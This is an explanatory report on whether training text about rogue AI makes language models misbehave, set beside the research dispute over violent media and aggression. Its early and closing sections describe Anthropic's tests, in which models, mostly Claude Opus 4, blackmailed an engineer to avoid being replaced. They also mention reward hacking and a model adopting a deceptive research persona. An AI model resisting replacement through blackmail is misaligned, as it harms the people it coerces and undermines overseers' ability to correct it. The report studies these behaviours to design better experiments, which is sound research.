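# Testing whether fiction about rogue AI makes models misbehave: lessons from the media violence controversy

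## The claim that stories taught AI models to misbehave

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that training an AI model on descriptions of misbehaving AI makes the model misbehave. Misalignment here means a gap between what an AI system does and what its developers or users want. The descriptions come from novels and films in which a computer turns against its crew, but also from news articles, forum arguments and research papers about how an AI system might deceive its supervisors. Fiction is only one part of AI discourse, the term for all text about AI systems.

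The hypothesis reached a wide public in May 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said it believed that text about rogue AI was behind a notorious result in its own safety tests, in which a model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. Psychologists have argued for decades over a similar claim, that violent films and games make people aggressive, and many of the difficulties they faced arise here too.

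### How a model takes in text

A large language model learns by predicting text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust it to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) slightly better. The resulting model can continue almost any document in the same genre, whether a recipe or a thriller. Some developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage at the end of pretraining in which they include selected or higher-quality text in the training data.

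Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on conversations, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks whose results can be checked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, raters compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as an email account or a command line, and work through a task over many steps.

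Stories about rogue machines are part of the pretraining data. Post-training may override their effects or fail to address them, and the explanation that Anthropic came to favour depends on post-training having failed to address them.

Researchers who want to test or change what a model learns often use synthetic documents, which are machine-written texts in the style of ordinary training data, such as blog posts or short stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's technical account of the blackmail problem, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that documents taught a model the content of its developer's principles better than the same content recast as chat. They guess that this is because a model gets most of its knowledge from documents and learns from chat mainly how to use it.

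### The blackmail test

Anthropic first described the test in May 2025, in the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Opus 4. Testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The testers also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

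Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs when the emails described a successor that was more capable and shared its values, and more often when they suggested that the successor had different values. The testers had limited the scenario to two options, blackmail or accepting replacement, because Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred milder means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when they were available.

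In June 2025 Anthropic extended the test to 16 models from several developers and named the behaviour agentic misalignment. This report uses the plainer term agentic misbehaviour, meaning harmful action that a model takes against its instructions or its operators' interests while using tools or pursuing a task. Willison describes the scenario in *Agentic Misalignment*. The company was now called "Summit Bridge", and the model worked as the agent that oversaw its email. An executive named Kyle was having the affair, and the model was about to be replaced by one with different values. In some versions the testers also gave the model the goal of serving American interests.

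The headline blackmail rates come from this second round. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) listed 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Each rate is based on 100 runs, so Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 of 100 attempts at one scenario.

The blackmail result is weak evidence about ordinary use. The researchers wrote that they had forced the models into a choice between failure and harm, and that they knew of no such case in real deployments. They also worried that the prompts set several important facts side by side, which may have produced a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage in the first act must go off later. A model told of an affair and a shutdown notice, and little else, may be inclined to use both. They also found, as Willison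 notes, that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often in runs where its written reasoning stated that the situation was real, which is harder to interpret.

Models from different developers behaved similarly, perhaps because these companies all train on much the same internet text. But all the models also received the same script with the same two options, which could have produced similar behavior even if their training text had differed.

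### How a belief became a proven cause

Anthropic published its explanation on 8 May 2026 in three forms, each worded differently. The shortest was a statement on the social network X. Vermes quotes it at the greatest length, in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*. The company said it believed that the behaviour had its "original source" in "internet text" depicting AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. It added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

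In the technical account, Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misbehaviour: training meant to instil good behaviour had rewarded the wrong thing, some other part of the training had generalised badly, or safety training had gaps. They concluded that the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of chat without tools. They think that in agentic scenarios the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI that it had learned in pretraining. The model had "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction, they wrote.

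Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the version for general readers, attributes the misbehaviour to tendencies in the pretrained model that post-training failed to discourage. It does not single out fiction as the source. The three accounts therefore give different causes (internet text, science fiction and the pretrained model), each presented as something the company believed. The experiments behind the announcement tested remedies, including new stories about well-behaved AI, but none retrained a model without the old stories about rogue AI.

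The headlines left out most of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reported that the company "has traced" the behaviour to science fiction in the training corpus, and omitted the word "original" from the quotation. Further down, the same article is more cautious, calling the explanation plausible but doubting that it is complete. Leistner, in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, quoted the company's belief accurately but narrowed "internet text" to fictional stories, and the headline presented the belief as a finding. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) changed the original source to the primary one, describing the blackmail as "primarily the result" of such text.

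Vermes kept the claim broad, counting journalism, speculation and social media posts along with fiction. Vermes objected that Anthropic, whose business is to build models that avoid such traps, was blaming everyone who had ever written about AI instead of its own training. The objection has some force against the sentence in the X statement that names internet text as the source, but less against the technical account, which explains the behavior mostly by a gap in Anthropic's own safety training.

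On 3 October 2026, the technology site Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented internet science fiction as the proven cause of the blackmail. The site also withdrew overly general claims based on the 96% rate and on the zero rates that Anthropic reported for later models. The revised article notes that Anthropic's work did not isolate science-fiction novels or online writers as the cause.

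### Where the hypothesis came from

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put forward the idea in an essay on the forum LessWrong on 2 March 2025, two months before the system card appeared. Writing under the forum name TurnTrout (2025), Turner argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that a powerful model which learns to predict a blog post about the bad goals of powerful models becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. The example shows that Turner worried at least as much about the writing of AI safety researchers as about films.

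Earlier experiments had given this idea some support. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes two of them. In one, from Anthropic, training on documents about reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) led a model to hack rewards. In the other, researchers trained a model on statements such as that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When told in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, the model replied in German. The statements only described how a chatbot behaves, and the model had to combine two of them to know which language to use. Self-fulfilling misalignment needs this mechanism, in which a model adopts behaviour that its training data attributes to an AI.

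Turner also pointed to a result from data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. When a model said it would rather stay switched on, one such method ranked a passage about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as the largest contributor among the candidates. The writer Gwern Branwen had already based a short story on the general idea.

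Transformer quotes Turner, who proposed the hypothesis, calling it still "pretty hypothetical", though the mechanism is probably real and would matter a great deal. Turner was struck by how closely the misbehaviour of recent models matches what people had predicted online. The forecasters may have been right, researchers may look only for what they already expect, and find it, or the forecasts may have helped to produce the behaviour. The match alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

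Turner also did not tell people to stop writing. After readers objected to the essay, Turner added a note asking developers to change how they train models and leave human conversation alone.

### Four claims in one

Much of the confusion in May 2026 arose because "stories taught Claude to blackmail" combines several claims. Each is clearer when stated as a counterfactual about a model trained the same way but without the text in question.

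1. Text about misbehaving AI can change a model's behaviour. For at least some model, a twin trained without such text would misbehave less.
2. Such text did change the behaviour of a named model. A Claude Opus 4 trained without it would blackmail in clearly fewer than 96 of 100 runs of the same scenario.
3. Fiction did it, and other AI discourse did not. A Claude Opus 4 trained without the stories, but with all the news, forum posts and safety research, would blackmail less often. One trained with the stories and without the rest would blackmail about as often as the real one.
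4. The text was the main source. A Claude Opus 4 trained without it would hardly blackmail at all, and no other single change to its training would lower the rate as far.

One good experiment on any model, even a small one, is enough to show that such text can change behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which credits the term self-fulfilling misalignment to Turner, reports an experiment of this kind on models of 6.9 billion parameters. That experiment cannot explain why Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle. To find that out, someone would have to retrain Claude Opus 4 or find a convincing substitute for retraining it.

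The system card documents a case in which text about misbehaving AI affected an early version of Claude Opus 4, though the text came from safety research rather than science fiction. The model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of Anthropic's own research papers, and even referred to "Jones Foods", a chicken producer the researchers had invented for their experiment. Anthropic attributed this to about 150,000 transcripts from the research, which had entered the pretraining data without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. After a few small experiments, the company judged it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model's behaviour more broadly. The case therefore supports only a narrow version of the claim, for one model and a quirk much milder than blackmail.

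A more basic difficulty in separating fiction from the rest is that the same stories appear outside fiction. Forum posts retell the plots of films, journalists illustrate articles about AI risk with HAL, and safety researchers write short stories to use as test scenarios. Removing every novel from the corpus would therefore leave in much of what happens in the novels. Turner's hypothesis does not require this separation. Transformer includes science fiction, alignment papers and news coverage in the "AI villain data" that a developer might filter out.

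The claim about the main source has another problem: when a behaviour needs two causes together, there is no fact about which contributed more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the text would cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 6%, and that keeping the text but filling the gap in safety training would cut it from 96% to 0%. The text would then account for 90 percentage points and the gap for 96, a total of 186 when there are only 96 to explain. The two figures overlap because blackmail in this example needs both the text and the gap. Anthropic's explanation has the same form, since it holds that pretraining supplied the behaviour and post-training failed to remove it. The term "original source" identifies where the behaviour entered, but not how large a share of it the text explains.

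One can also accept the modest claims and reject the large one. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that post-training affects a model's alignment much more than pretraining does. If that is right, a model trained without the stories might behave somewhat better, but the developer's choices in post-training would still determine most of how it acts.

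## What the dispute over violent media established

Psychologists who study violent media also had to separate the modest claim that violent films and games make people more aggressive from the larger claim that games cause shootings. They studied the first, while politicians and journalists were mostly interested in the second. The psychologists usually defined aggression as any act intended to harm someone who wants to avoid it, which includes a shove or a piece of gossip as well as an assault. After four decades of studies, researchers still disagree, but the argument is now about small effects. The studies have also revealed several ways that seemingly careful research can mislead.

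Most of the results are correlations, written r. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, 1 means a perfect one, and a negative value means that one thing falls as the other rises. The correlations in this dispute are low. If the correlation between violent play and aggression is 0.2, a player in the upper half for violent play has about a 56% chance of also being in the upper half for aggression, rather than the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. If the correlation is 0.06, the chance is about 52%.

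### Laboratory experiments and the results nobody published

In the typical experiment, researchers randomly assign students to play a violent or a non-violent game for about 15 minutes. Each student then gets a chance to be unpleasant to a stranger, often by choosing how loud a blast of noise the stranger will hear. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in temper, sex and everything else, so a difference in how they treat the stranger must come from the games or from chance. But the games often differed in difficulty or pace as well as violence, so the violence may not be the cause.

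In 2010 Craig Anderson and colleagues published *Violent Video Game Effects on Aggression, Empathy, and Prosocial Behavior*, a meta-analysis that both sides have argued about since. It averaged the results of many studies, with more than 130,000 participants in total, and gave larger studies more weight. The average effects were around r = 0.2, and 0.21 for short-term experiments on aggressive behaviour. Anderson's team reported little evidence of publication bias. The experiments they rated as best practice showed larger effects, as one would expect if the effect were real and careless methods obscured it. In the title of a commentary, the psychologist Rowell Huesmann described the work as nailing the coffin shut on doubts.

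Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are published but those that find none are not. It distorts the literature most when studies are small. With 100 participants, a correlation must be about 0.2 or more to count as statistically significant by the usual standard. Suppose the true correlation is 0.05, twenty teams each test 100 students, and journals accept only significant results. One or two teams will find a correlation above 0.2 by luck. Only their studies will be published, so the average published correlation will be above 0.2.

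Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder reanalysed Anderson's data in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior* (2017) and found signs of selection for significant results. Among the experiments on aggressive behaviour, those with larger samples showed smaller effects, and suspiciously many results were only just statistically significant. This pattern was strongest among the best-practice experiments. Anderson's quality filter had excluded nearly all the non-significant results, so the best-practice experiments may have shown larger effects only because they were more strongly selected for significance.

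After correction for the bias, the short-term effect on behaviour was 0.15 at most and possibly as small as 0.02. One method, which estimates the effect from the spread of the significant results, put it at 0.08. An experiment needs about 140 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.21, and about 960 to detect one of 0.08. Four in five of the best-practice experiments had fewer than 140 participants.

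Kepes, Bushman and Anderson conceded in their reply, *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*, that selective publishing had damaged the evidence. They removed outlying studies, averaged the five most precise ones and tried several other corrections. Many of these changed the estimate little, and they concluded that the literature overstates the effect only modestly. Hilgard thought several of the corrections left much of the bias in place. By the end of the exchange, neither side denied publication bias, but the estimated size of the effect depended on which correction one trusted.

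New experiments are a better way to resolve the dispute than new corrections. In *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio*, Hilgard (2019) reported an experiment in which 275 male students played versions of a single game. Changes to the graphics, sound and story made some versions violent and others much less so, while the underlying game stayed the same. The violence had no detectable effect on how the students behaved afterwards. A sample of that size would very probably have revealed an effect of 0.21, but could easily have missed one of 0.08.

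In all these experiments, fifteen minutes of play is a poor stand-in for years of it, however large the sample. In a peer review posted on the annotation site Hypothesis, the statistician Maya Mathur objected to treating laboratory experiments as the strongest evidence in this field just because they randomise.

### Surveys and the choice of what to hold constant

Surveys capture what people play in ordinary life, but people choose their own games. This self-selection can produce a correlation between violent games and aggression even if the games have no effect. Teenagers who already like fighting may prefer violent games. Boys play more violent games than girls and also behave more aggressively, so a survey that ignored sex would find a correlation for that reason alone.

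The most careful survey, *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019), covered 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15 and an equal number of their carers. It was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed and accepted the methods and analysis before anyone knew the results, so a null result had the same chance of being published as a positive one.

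The teenagers named the three games they had played most in the past month and estimated their hours. A coder who did not know the study's purpose then checked whether each game carried the official European label for violent content. Carers rated each teenager's conduct on five items, such as whether the teenager often fought with or bullied other children. Some teenagers exaggerate everything in a questionnaire, so if they report both their games and their fights, the exaggeration alone will create a correlation. Using separate sources prevents this familiar error.

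Przybylski and Weinstein found a correlation of 0.01 between playing violent video games and aggressive behaviour, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.10. They had committed in advance to comparing it with the 0.21 found in earlier surveys, which the interval clearly excludes. The interval does not exclude an effect of 0.06 or 0.08, and a year later the argument centred on effects of that size.

They also showed that they could easily have published the opposite result. One question asked the teenagers whether they spent a lot of time playing video games, with no mention of violence, and the answers correlated at 0.25 with the carers' ratings of aggression. Without a registered plan, a researcher who wanted a positive result could have based a paper on that correlation. Earlier researchers had used this freedom to choose among measures, perhaps without noticing. In different papers on the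 same survey from Singapore, researchers had scored violent play from different sets of questions.

*The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalyzes the British data and reaches the opposite conclusion. It attributes the null result to overcontrol and to poor measures of aggression and exposure. With a more detailed coding of how violent each game is, and without the overcontrol, the data show a link between violent play and aggression.

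Overcontrol means holding constant something that lies on the path from cause to effect. Suppose researchers take 100 teenagers who play violent games and 100 who do not, and divide each group by temper.

| | Players | Non-players |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-tempered | 60, of whom 30 get into fights | 40, of whom 20 get into fights |
| Calm | 40, of whom 4 get into fights | 60, of whom 6 get into fights |
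| All | 34 of 100 get into fights | 26 of 100 get into fights |

Suppose 34% of teenagers who play violent games get into fights, compared with 26% of those who don't. Among hot-tempered teenagers, half of each group fights, and among calm ones, a tenth of each does, so the difference disappears once temper is held constant. If the games made some players hot-tempered, adjusting for temper hides a real effect, because the games led to fights by changing temper. If hot-tempered teenagers simply like violent games more, the adjustment correctly removes a false effect. The figures would be the same in both cases. Deciding between them requires knowing whether the gaming or the temper came first, which a survey taken on one occasion can't show.

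Przybylski and Weinstein controlled for the teenagers' sex and four scores for aggressive personality: physical aggression, verbal aggression, anger and hostility. The physical aggression score alone correlated at 0.62 with the carers' ratings of behaviour, so it measured something very close to the outcome, and the complaint about overcontrol is fair. But with no controls, the correlation between violent play and aggression in these data was still 0.08. Overcontrol can therefore explain the fall from 0.08 to 0.01, but not the gap between 0.08 and 0.21.

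The rest has to come from the new measures. The reanalysis's criticism of the old measure is reasonable, since a badge that a game either has or lacks measures violence crudely, and crude measurement weakens correlations. But the researchers chose the new coding after the null result was public, which is the kind of choice registration exists to prevent. The argument and much of the wording come from Miles-Novelo's 2022 dissertation, *Media effects research*, for which Craig Anderson was an adviser. That does not make the reanalysis wrong, but the people who have so far found a link in the data are close to the original claim.

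### Following the same people over time

In longitudinal studies, researchers question the same people at least twice, which helps establish the order of events. If playing violent games in January predicts aggression in July among people who were equally aggressive in January, aggression cannot be the reason they played, at least not in any simple way.

*The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* (Greitemeyer, 2019), a study of 980 American adults, shows the difference this makes. People who played more violent games at the start reported slightly more aggression six months later, with a correlation of 0.13. After Greitemeyer controlled for their initial aggression, friends' play, age and sex, their own play no longer predicted later aggression, and the estimate turned slightly negative. Their friends' play weakly predicted it. Greitemeyer, who believes that violent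 games raise aggression, took this as a sign that aggression spreads from players to the people around them. However, the participants had described their friends' habits themselves, and someone who has become more quarrelsome may also see their friends differently.

In *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) pooled longitudinal studies covering 28 samples and about 21,000 young people. The average effect was r = 0.059, with an interval from 0.034 to 0.084, and they found no sign of publication bias. An earlier meta-analysis of longitudinal studies, by Anna Prescott and colleagues, had found a nearly identical effect of 0.078, but the two teams drew opposite conclusions. Prescott's team saw evidence of a meaningful long-term effect. Drummond's team had announced before the analysis that it would treat anything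 under 0.10 as no support for one, because ordinary flaws in study design can produce correlations of that size.

The threshold is a convention, as Drummond and colleagues admit. One reviewer of their paper wanted it set at about 0.04 and another at about 0.2, and the same average would have counted as a positive finding under the lower threshold. Johannes Breuer, a psychologist who commented on the earlier meta-analysis in Scientific American, also called effects below 0.1 trivial, following a common rule of thumb. Breuer pointed to a more basic weakness as well, which is that studies use different criteria for which games are violent, and some of those criteria would include Super Mario Bros.

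Differences between studies are better evidence that flaws matter. Drummond and colleagues gave each study points for practices such as independent ratings of the games, a standard measure of aggression and preregistration, which means recording the analysis plan in advance. Effects were smaller in studies with more points, and in an exploratory analysis, studies with many points averaged 0.012, indistinguishable from zero. Studies that cited no conflicting research averaged 0.114, compared with 0.032 for the others. Effects were also slightly smaller over longer periods, which counts somewhat against the idea that harm builds up. The number of control variables made no reliable difference, so overcontrol is unlikely to be the general reason these effects are small.

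Anderson's team found that the best studies showed the largest effects, while Drummond's team found that they showed the smallest. Each team judged the studies by its own list of best practices. People who know the literature can write a list that favours the studies they already believe, even if they finalise it before running the analysis, as Drummond's team did.

Researchers were still arguing in June 2026, this time over a two-year study of Czech adolescents. In *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026) answered a reanalysis of their data by Zhaojun Teng and Brad Bushman. Much of the paper concerns how to score a teenager who plays several games. Lacko and colleagues had used the most violent game each teenager named, while Teng and Bushman used an average that also took account of playing time. Lacko and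 colleagues reran the analysis with several scoring methods. Some results changed, but no method gave consistent evidence of harm. They also found that the averages in the reanalysis did not always match the raw data. For example, one participant had played games scored 2, 4 and 3, which average 3, but the reanalysis listed the average as 4.

Their deeper complaint is about the theory. According to Anderson and Bushman's General Aggression Model, violent media make aggressive thoughts and feelings more likely, and repetition turns these into habits. By Lacko and colleagues' account, Teng and Bushman suggested that the study found no change because the harm had happened before the study began, and they explained a fall in aggression after violent play with an idea that the model's own supporters reject. If increases, decreases and null results can all fit a theory, no study can count against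 it. To make the theory testable, its supporters would have to state in advance how large an effect they expect, at what age and after how much play.

Random assignment over a longer period would avoid both the short sessions of the laboratory and the self-selection of the surveys. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn and colleagues randomly assigned adults to two months of the violent *Grand Theft Auto V*, the non-violent life simulation *The Sims 3*, or no game. The *Grand Theft Auto* group played for about 35 hours on average, and the *Sims* group for about 32. The violent game made no significant difference on a large set of tests, including questionnaires and behavioural measures of aggression and empathy, either immediately afterwards or two months later.

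The study's weakness is its small sample, with about 25 people in each group. A simple comparison of two groups that small has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, roughly twice what Anderson's estimate implies. Measuring everyone before and after improves the odds somewhat. The study makes a dramatic effect from 35 hours of play unlikely, but it could not have detected the small effects that the two sides still argue about. *Exploring the impact of violence in video games* (Roy and Coll, 2024) describes a later experiment with a similar result, in which a few weeks of violent play did not change how men with little gaming experience responded to other people's pain, either in their behaviour or in their brain activity.

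### Field data and the evening people would have had otherwise

Johannes and colleagues (2022) obtained playing times from the companies behind two shooting games, which removes the errors people make when they estimate their own hours. According to PsyPost's *Playing violent video games does not appear to have a meaningful impact*, they followed 1,092 players of *Apex Legends* and 1,488 players of *Outriders* through three surveys about two weeks apart, and time spent playing had no significant effect on aggressive feelings. Everyone in the study already played a violent game, so it compares more play with less. It also measures aggressive feelings, while most of the dispute is about aggressive acts.

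*Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (2009), by the economists Gordon Dahl and Stefano DellaVigna, used police records, which measure the most serious acts. The economists compared assaults on days with larger and smaller audiences for violent films in the United States between 1995 and 2004. Some weekends bring a violent blockbuster to cinemas and others a family comedy, for reasons that have little to do with how many people were going to get into fights. For each additional million people watching a violent film, there were 1.1% to 1.3% fewer assaults between six in the evening and midnight, and the drop was larger between midnight and six in the morning. Dahl and DellaVigna estimated that violent films prevented almost 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

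Assaults fell partly because people sitting in a cinema cannot be fighting outside a bar. In the hours after the film, self-selection unexpectedly helped to reduce assaults. Violent films attract people who are more likely to commit assaults, and an evening at the cinema replaces one in which they would have drunk more alcohol, an effect called substitution. The fall lasted only for the evening, but Dahl and DellaVigna found no rebound in the following three weeks. Their method could not measure effects over years.

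Whether violent films increase violence depends on what they are compared with, so the field study and the laboratory results can both be right. The laboratory experiments compare a violent film with a harmless one, while the field study compares it with whatever the audience would have done instead. A violent film might make people a little more aggressive than a comedy would have, but still lead to less violence than if they had spent the night drinking.

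Broad trends are much weaker evidence. In Scientific American's *GTA has always raised anxieties over video games and violence*, the psychologist Chris Ferguson, one of Drummond's co-authors, points out that Americans play more violent games than ever while the violent crime rate has rarely been lower. The rate fell by 49% between 1993 and 2022. Bushman replies that it would have fallen further without the games. So much else changed in those years that the figures are compatible with either view.

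### How much the two sides agree, and what the public heard

The results of the rival meta-analyses are closer than their conclusions suggest. In *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis “Wars” on Violent Video Games*, Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele traced part of the conflict to the habit of reporting one average effect and whether it is statistically significant, which hides how much the effects vary from study to study. When they estimated the full spread of effects in each of the prominent meta-analyses, the results were broadly consistent, with effects that were mostly positive and mostly small. Researchers still disagree about whether these effects are real or an artefact of method, and whether they matter if they are real. Pooling the same studies again cannot settle the first question, because averaging does not remove a flaw that many studies share, and the second is partly a question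 of values.

In August 2015, a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) reported "a consistent relation" between violent video games and increased aggression in behaviour, thoughts and feelings, as quoted in Neuroscience News' *Insufficient Evidence to Link Violent Video Games to Violent Crimes*. It found too little evidence to say whether the link extends to crime. Critics attacked the report's confident wording and the meta-analysis behind it. *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* (2020) redid that meta-analysis, had difficulty reproducing it and found only a negligible link with aggressive behaviour. Ferguson, who worked on the reanalysis, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression* that the evidence had never been sufficient for the 2015 conclusions.

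Some of the criticism came from inside the APA. In *Societal Violence and Video Games* (2017), its media psychology division, Division 46, told journalists and policy makers that they do the public a disservice when they link real violence to the games a perpetrator played. The APA revised its position in 2020. It still reported a small, reliable association between games and aggressive outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but it warned against attributing violence to games, because politicians and reporters had cited its 2015 resolution as proof that games cause mass shootings.

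Coverage then distorted the revised statement in the opposite direction. The statement said that there was "insufficient scientific evidence to support a causal link" between violent games and violent behaviour. GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour* reported this as a position that there is no causal link, a much stronger claim that treats a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (2024) criticised the statement from the other side, calling the sentence reasonable when read carefully but counting it among the authoritative-sounding statements that muddle public understanding. The earlier distortion had turned a finding about shoving into a finding about shootings. Coverage of Anthropic's announcement in May 2026 made the same kind of change within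 a day or so, when it presented the company's belief as a discovery.

### From players to models

Self-selection has troubled every survey of video game players, because players choose their own games. A properly run training experiment avoids this problem, since models do not choose their training data. A developer can train one model on a corpus that contains stories about rogue AI and another on the same corpus without them, whereas nobody could raise the same child both with and without violent games. The problem returns when someone compares finished models from different companies, because a company that picks different documents usually does its post-training differently too.

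Substitution and overcontrol remain possible. If a developer removes the stories, the model trains on less text or on replacement text. The replacement, rather than the absence of the stories, may then change the model's behaviour, much as missing an evening of drinking changed the behaviour of cinema audiences. Overcontrol would occur if a researcher compared models only after matching them on how readily they describe AI systems as dangerous. If the stories affect behaviour by making models expect AI to be dangerous, the matching would remove the effect under study.

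The largest difference is that pretraining trains a model to predict the text of every document, including what a fictional AI does next, while teenagers playing a violent game aren't trained to predict what its criminal will do. A pretrained model can therefore write a murderous computer's lines, and no experiment is needed to establish that. The open question is whether an assistant behaves like that computer after post-training, when its task is to handle email and nobody has asked for a story. The stories are also about AI systems, and the assistant's instructions often identify it as one, while few players believe they are the criminal in the game. For both reasons, imitation is more plausible in models than in people. The effects on teenagers were weak, but they would be little guide to the effects on models even if they had been strong.

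People also know they are in a study. In *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) told some participants that the researchers wanted to confirm that violent games increase aggression, and told others that the researchers expected no effect. In two experiments, with 788 and 1,182 people, violent play was associated with aggression only among those told that no effect was expected. Habitual players appeared less aggressive when they thought the study was meant to blame their games. A model has no gaming habit to defend, but it can respond to signs that it is being tested. Claude Opus 4 seemed to do this when it blackmailed more often in runs where it had judged the scenario to be real.

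Psychologists can study many more independent subjects than AI researchers can. Przybylski and Weinstein studied 1,004 teenagers, each with a separate upbringing. The 96% blackmail rate comes from 100 runs of a single model, Claude Opus 4, which is like questioning one teenager 100 times. More runs would give a more exact rate for that model, but they wouldn't show how much the rate depends on the training seed, which sets the random starting point and data order of a training run. Models that differ only in seed can behave differently, so comparing models trained with and without the stories requires several of each. Pretraining is so expensive that researchers can often afford only a few models, usually small ones. With so few, chance differences between models can be large. A laboratory that trained five pairs and reported only the pair that differed most would repeat the mistake of the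 unpublished game experiments, with a far smaller sample.

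## Rival explanations and the controls that separate them

Assigning training text at random removes self-selection, but a researcher still has to know how the texts differ and what else could make an agent blackmail someone. Anthropic's explanation is that science fiction influenced the agent's actions. At least five other explanations also fit the finding that the agent resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, and some could be true alongside Anthropic's. Experiments can distinguish these explanations because they predict different effects from changing the prompt, the post-training or the training text.

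### How a story could reach an agent

The route begins in pretraining, where the data includes many stories in which a machine fights back when people try to switch it off. *Alignment Pretraining* calls the result an alignment prior, meaning the mix of good and bad behaviour that a pretrained model draws on when prompted to play a particular character.

The model must then apply what it has read about AI systems to itself. Researchers call this out-of-context learning, in which a model acts on a statement from its training documents when those documents are not in its prompt. The model that replied in German as Pangolin did this. In the blackmail test, the statement would be something like "AI systems resist being shut down", and the prompt tells the model that it is an AI system. Finally, post-training must leave the expectation in place, as Anthropic thinks its mostly chat-based safety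 training did.

The account is less clear about what happens when the model reads the test prompt, because it comes in two versions. In the plot version, the model recognises the emails as the opening of a thriller and writes the next scene. In the identity version, the model expects AI systems to protect themselves and sees itself as an AI system. This version doesn't require the model to recognise a plot.

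A tester could separate the two explanations by making the emails less dramatic. The shutdown notice could appear in a routine maintenance schedule, and the executive's secret could be a false expense claim among dozens of dull messages. This should reduce blackmail if the plot matters, but make little difference if identity does. The tester would need to check that the model still noticed the secret. Another test could keep the thriller plot but tell the model that it is a human assistant about to lose the job. That should reduce blackmail if identity matters, but make little difference if the plot does.

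Kutasov and colleagues combine the two versions, and their most direct evidence is about identity. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research and varied the AI's name. It misbehaved significantly more under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. This supports the step about post-training, since the good behaviour seems to be partly tied to the name. It does not show what the model draws on under other names, which could be science fiction, human villains or just the goal in the prompt.

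### Explanations that need no rogue AI

The motive for blackmail may come from the prompt itself. In a transcript that Kutasov and colleagues published, the model starts from its "primary goal of serving American interests", notes that it cannot serve them once decommissioned, and concludes that the affair gives it the most effective leverage. A model that had never been trained on stories about rogue AI could reason the same way, because almost any goal is easier to pursue while switched on. If this is the whole explanation, blackmail should disappear when the tester removes the goal, or when the replacement model would serve the goal just as well.

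The original test of Claude Opus 4 comes close to the second condition, since the model usually chose blackmail even when a more capable successor shared its values. A model that cared only about its goals would have had little reason to object to being replaced. The blackmail rate was higher when the successor's values differed, so goals probably explain part of the behavior. We can't tell from the transcript how much they explain, because fictional computers reason in the same way. HAL, for example, kills to protect a mission.

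A model that blackmails someone over an affair may be imitating people rather than fictional AIs. Crime novels and court reports probably contain far more human blackmailers than science fiction contains blackmailing computers. If the model is imitating people, it should still blackmail after training on a corpus with no AI in it, and extra stories about human villains should raise the rate as much as extra stories about AI villains. If stories about AI are the cause, the AI villains should have the larger effect. Comparing the four main models in *Alignment Pretraining* cannot separate these explanations, because none of them received extra text about human wrongdoing.

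Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail includes a gap in safety training. The rival explanation is that the gap was enough, and that any capable model with no practice at behaving well with tools would have blackmailed Kyle, whatever it had read. Filling the gap should lower the blackmail rate under either explanation, so a drop alone would not show which is right. Testing them requires four kinds of model, trained with or without rogue-AI stories and with or without safety examples that involve tools. If the stories matter, they should raise the blackmail rate among models that lack the safety examples. If only the gap matters, the stories should make no difference, with or without the safety examples.

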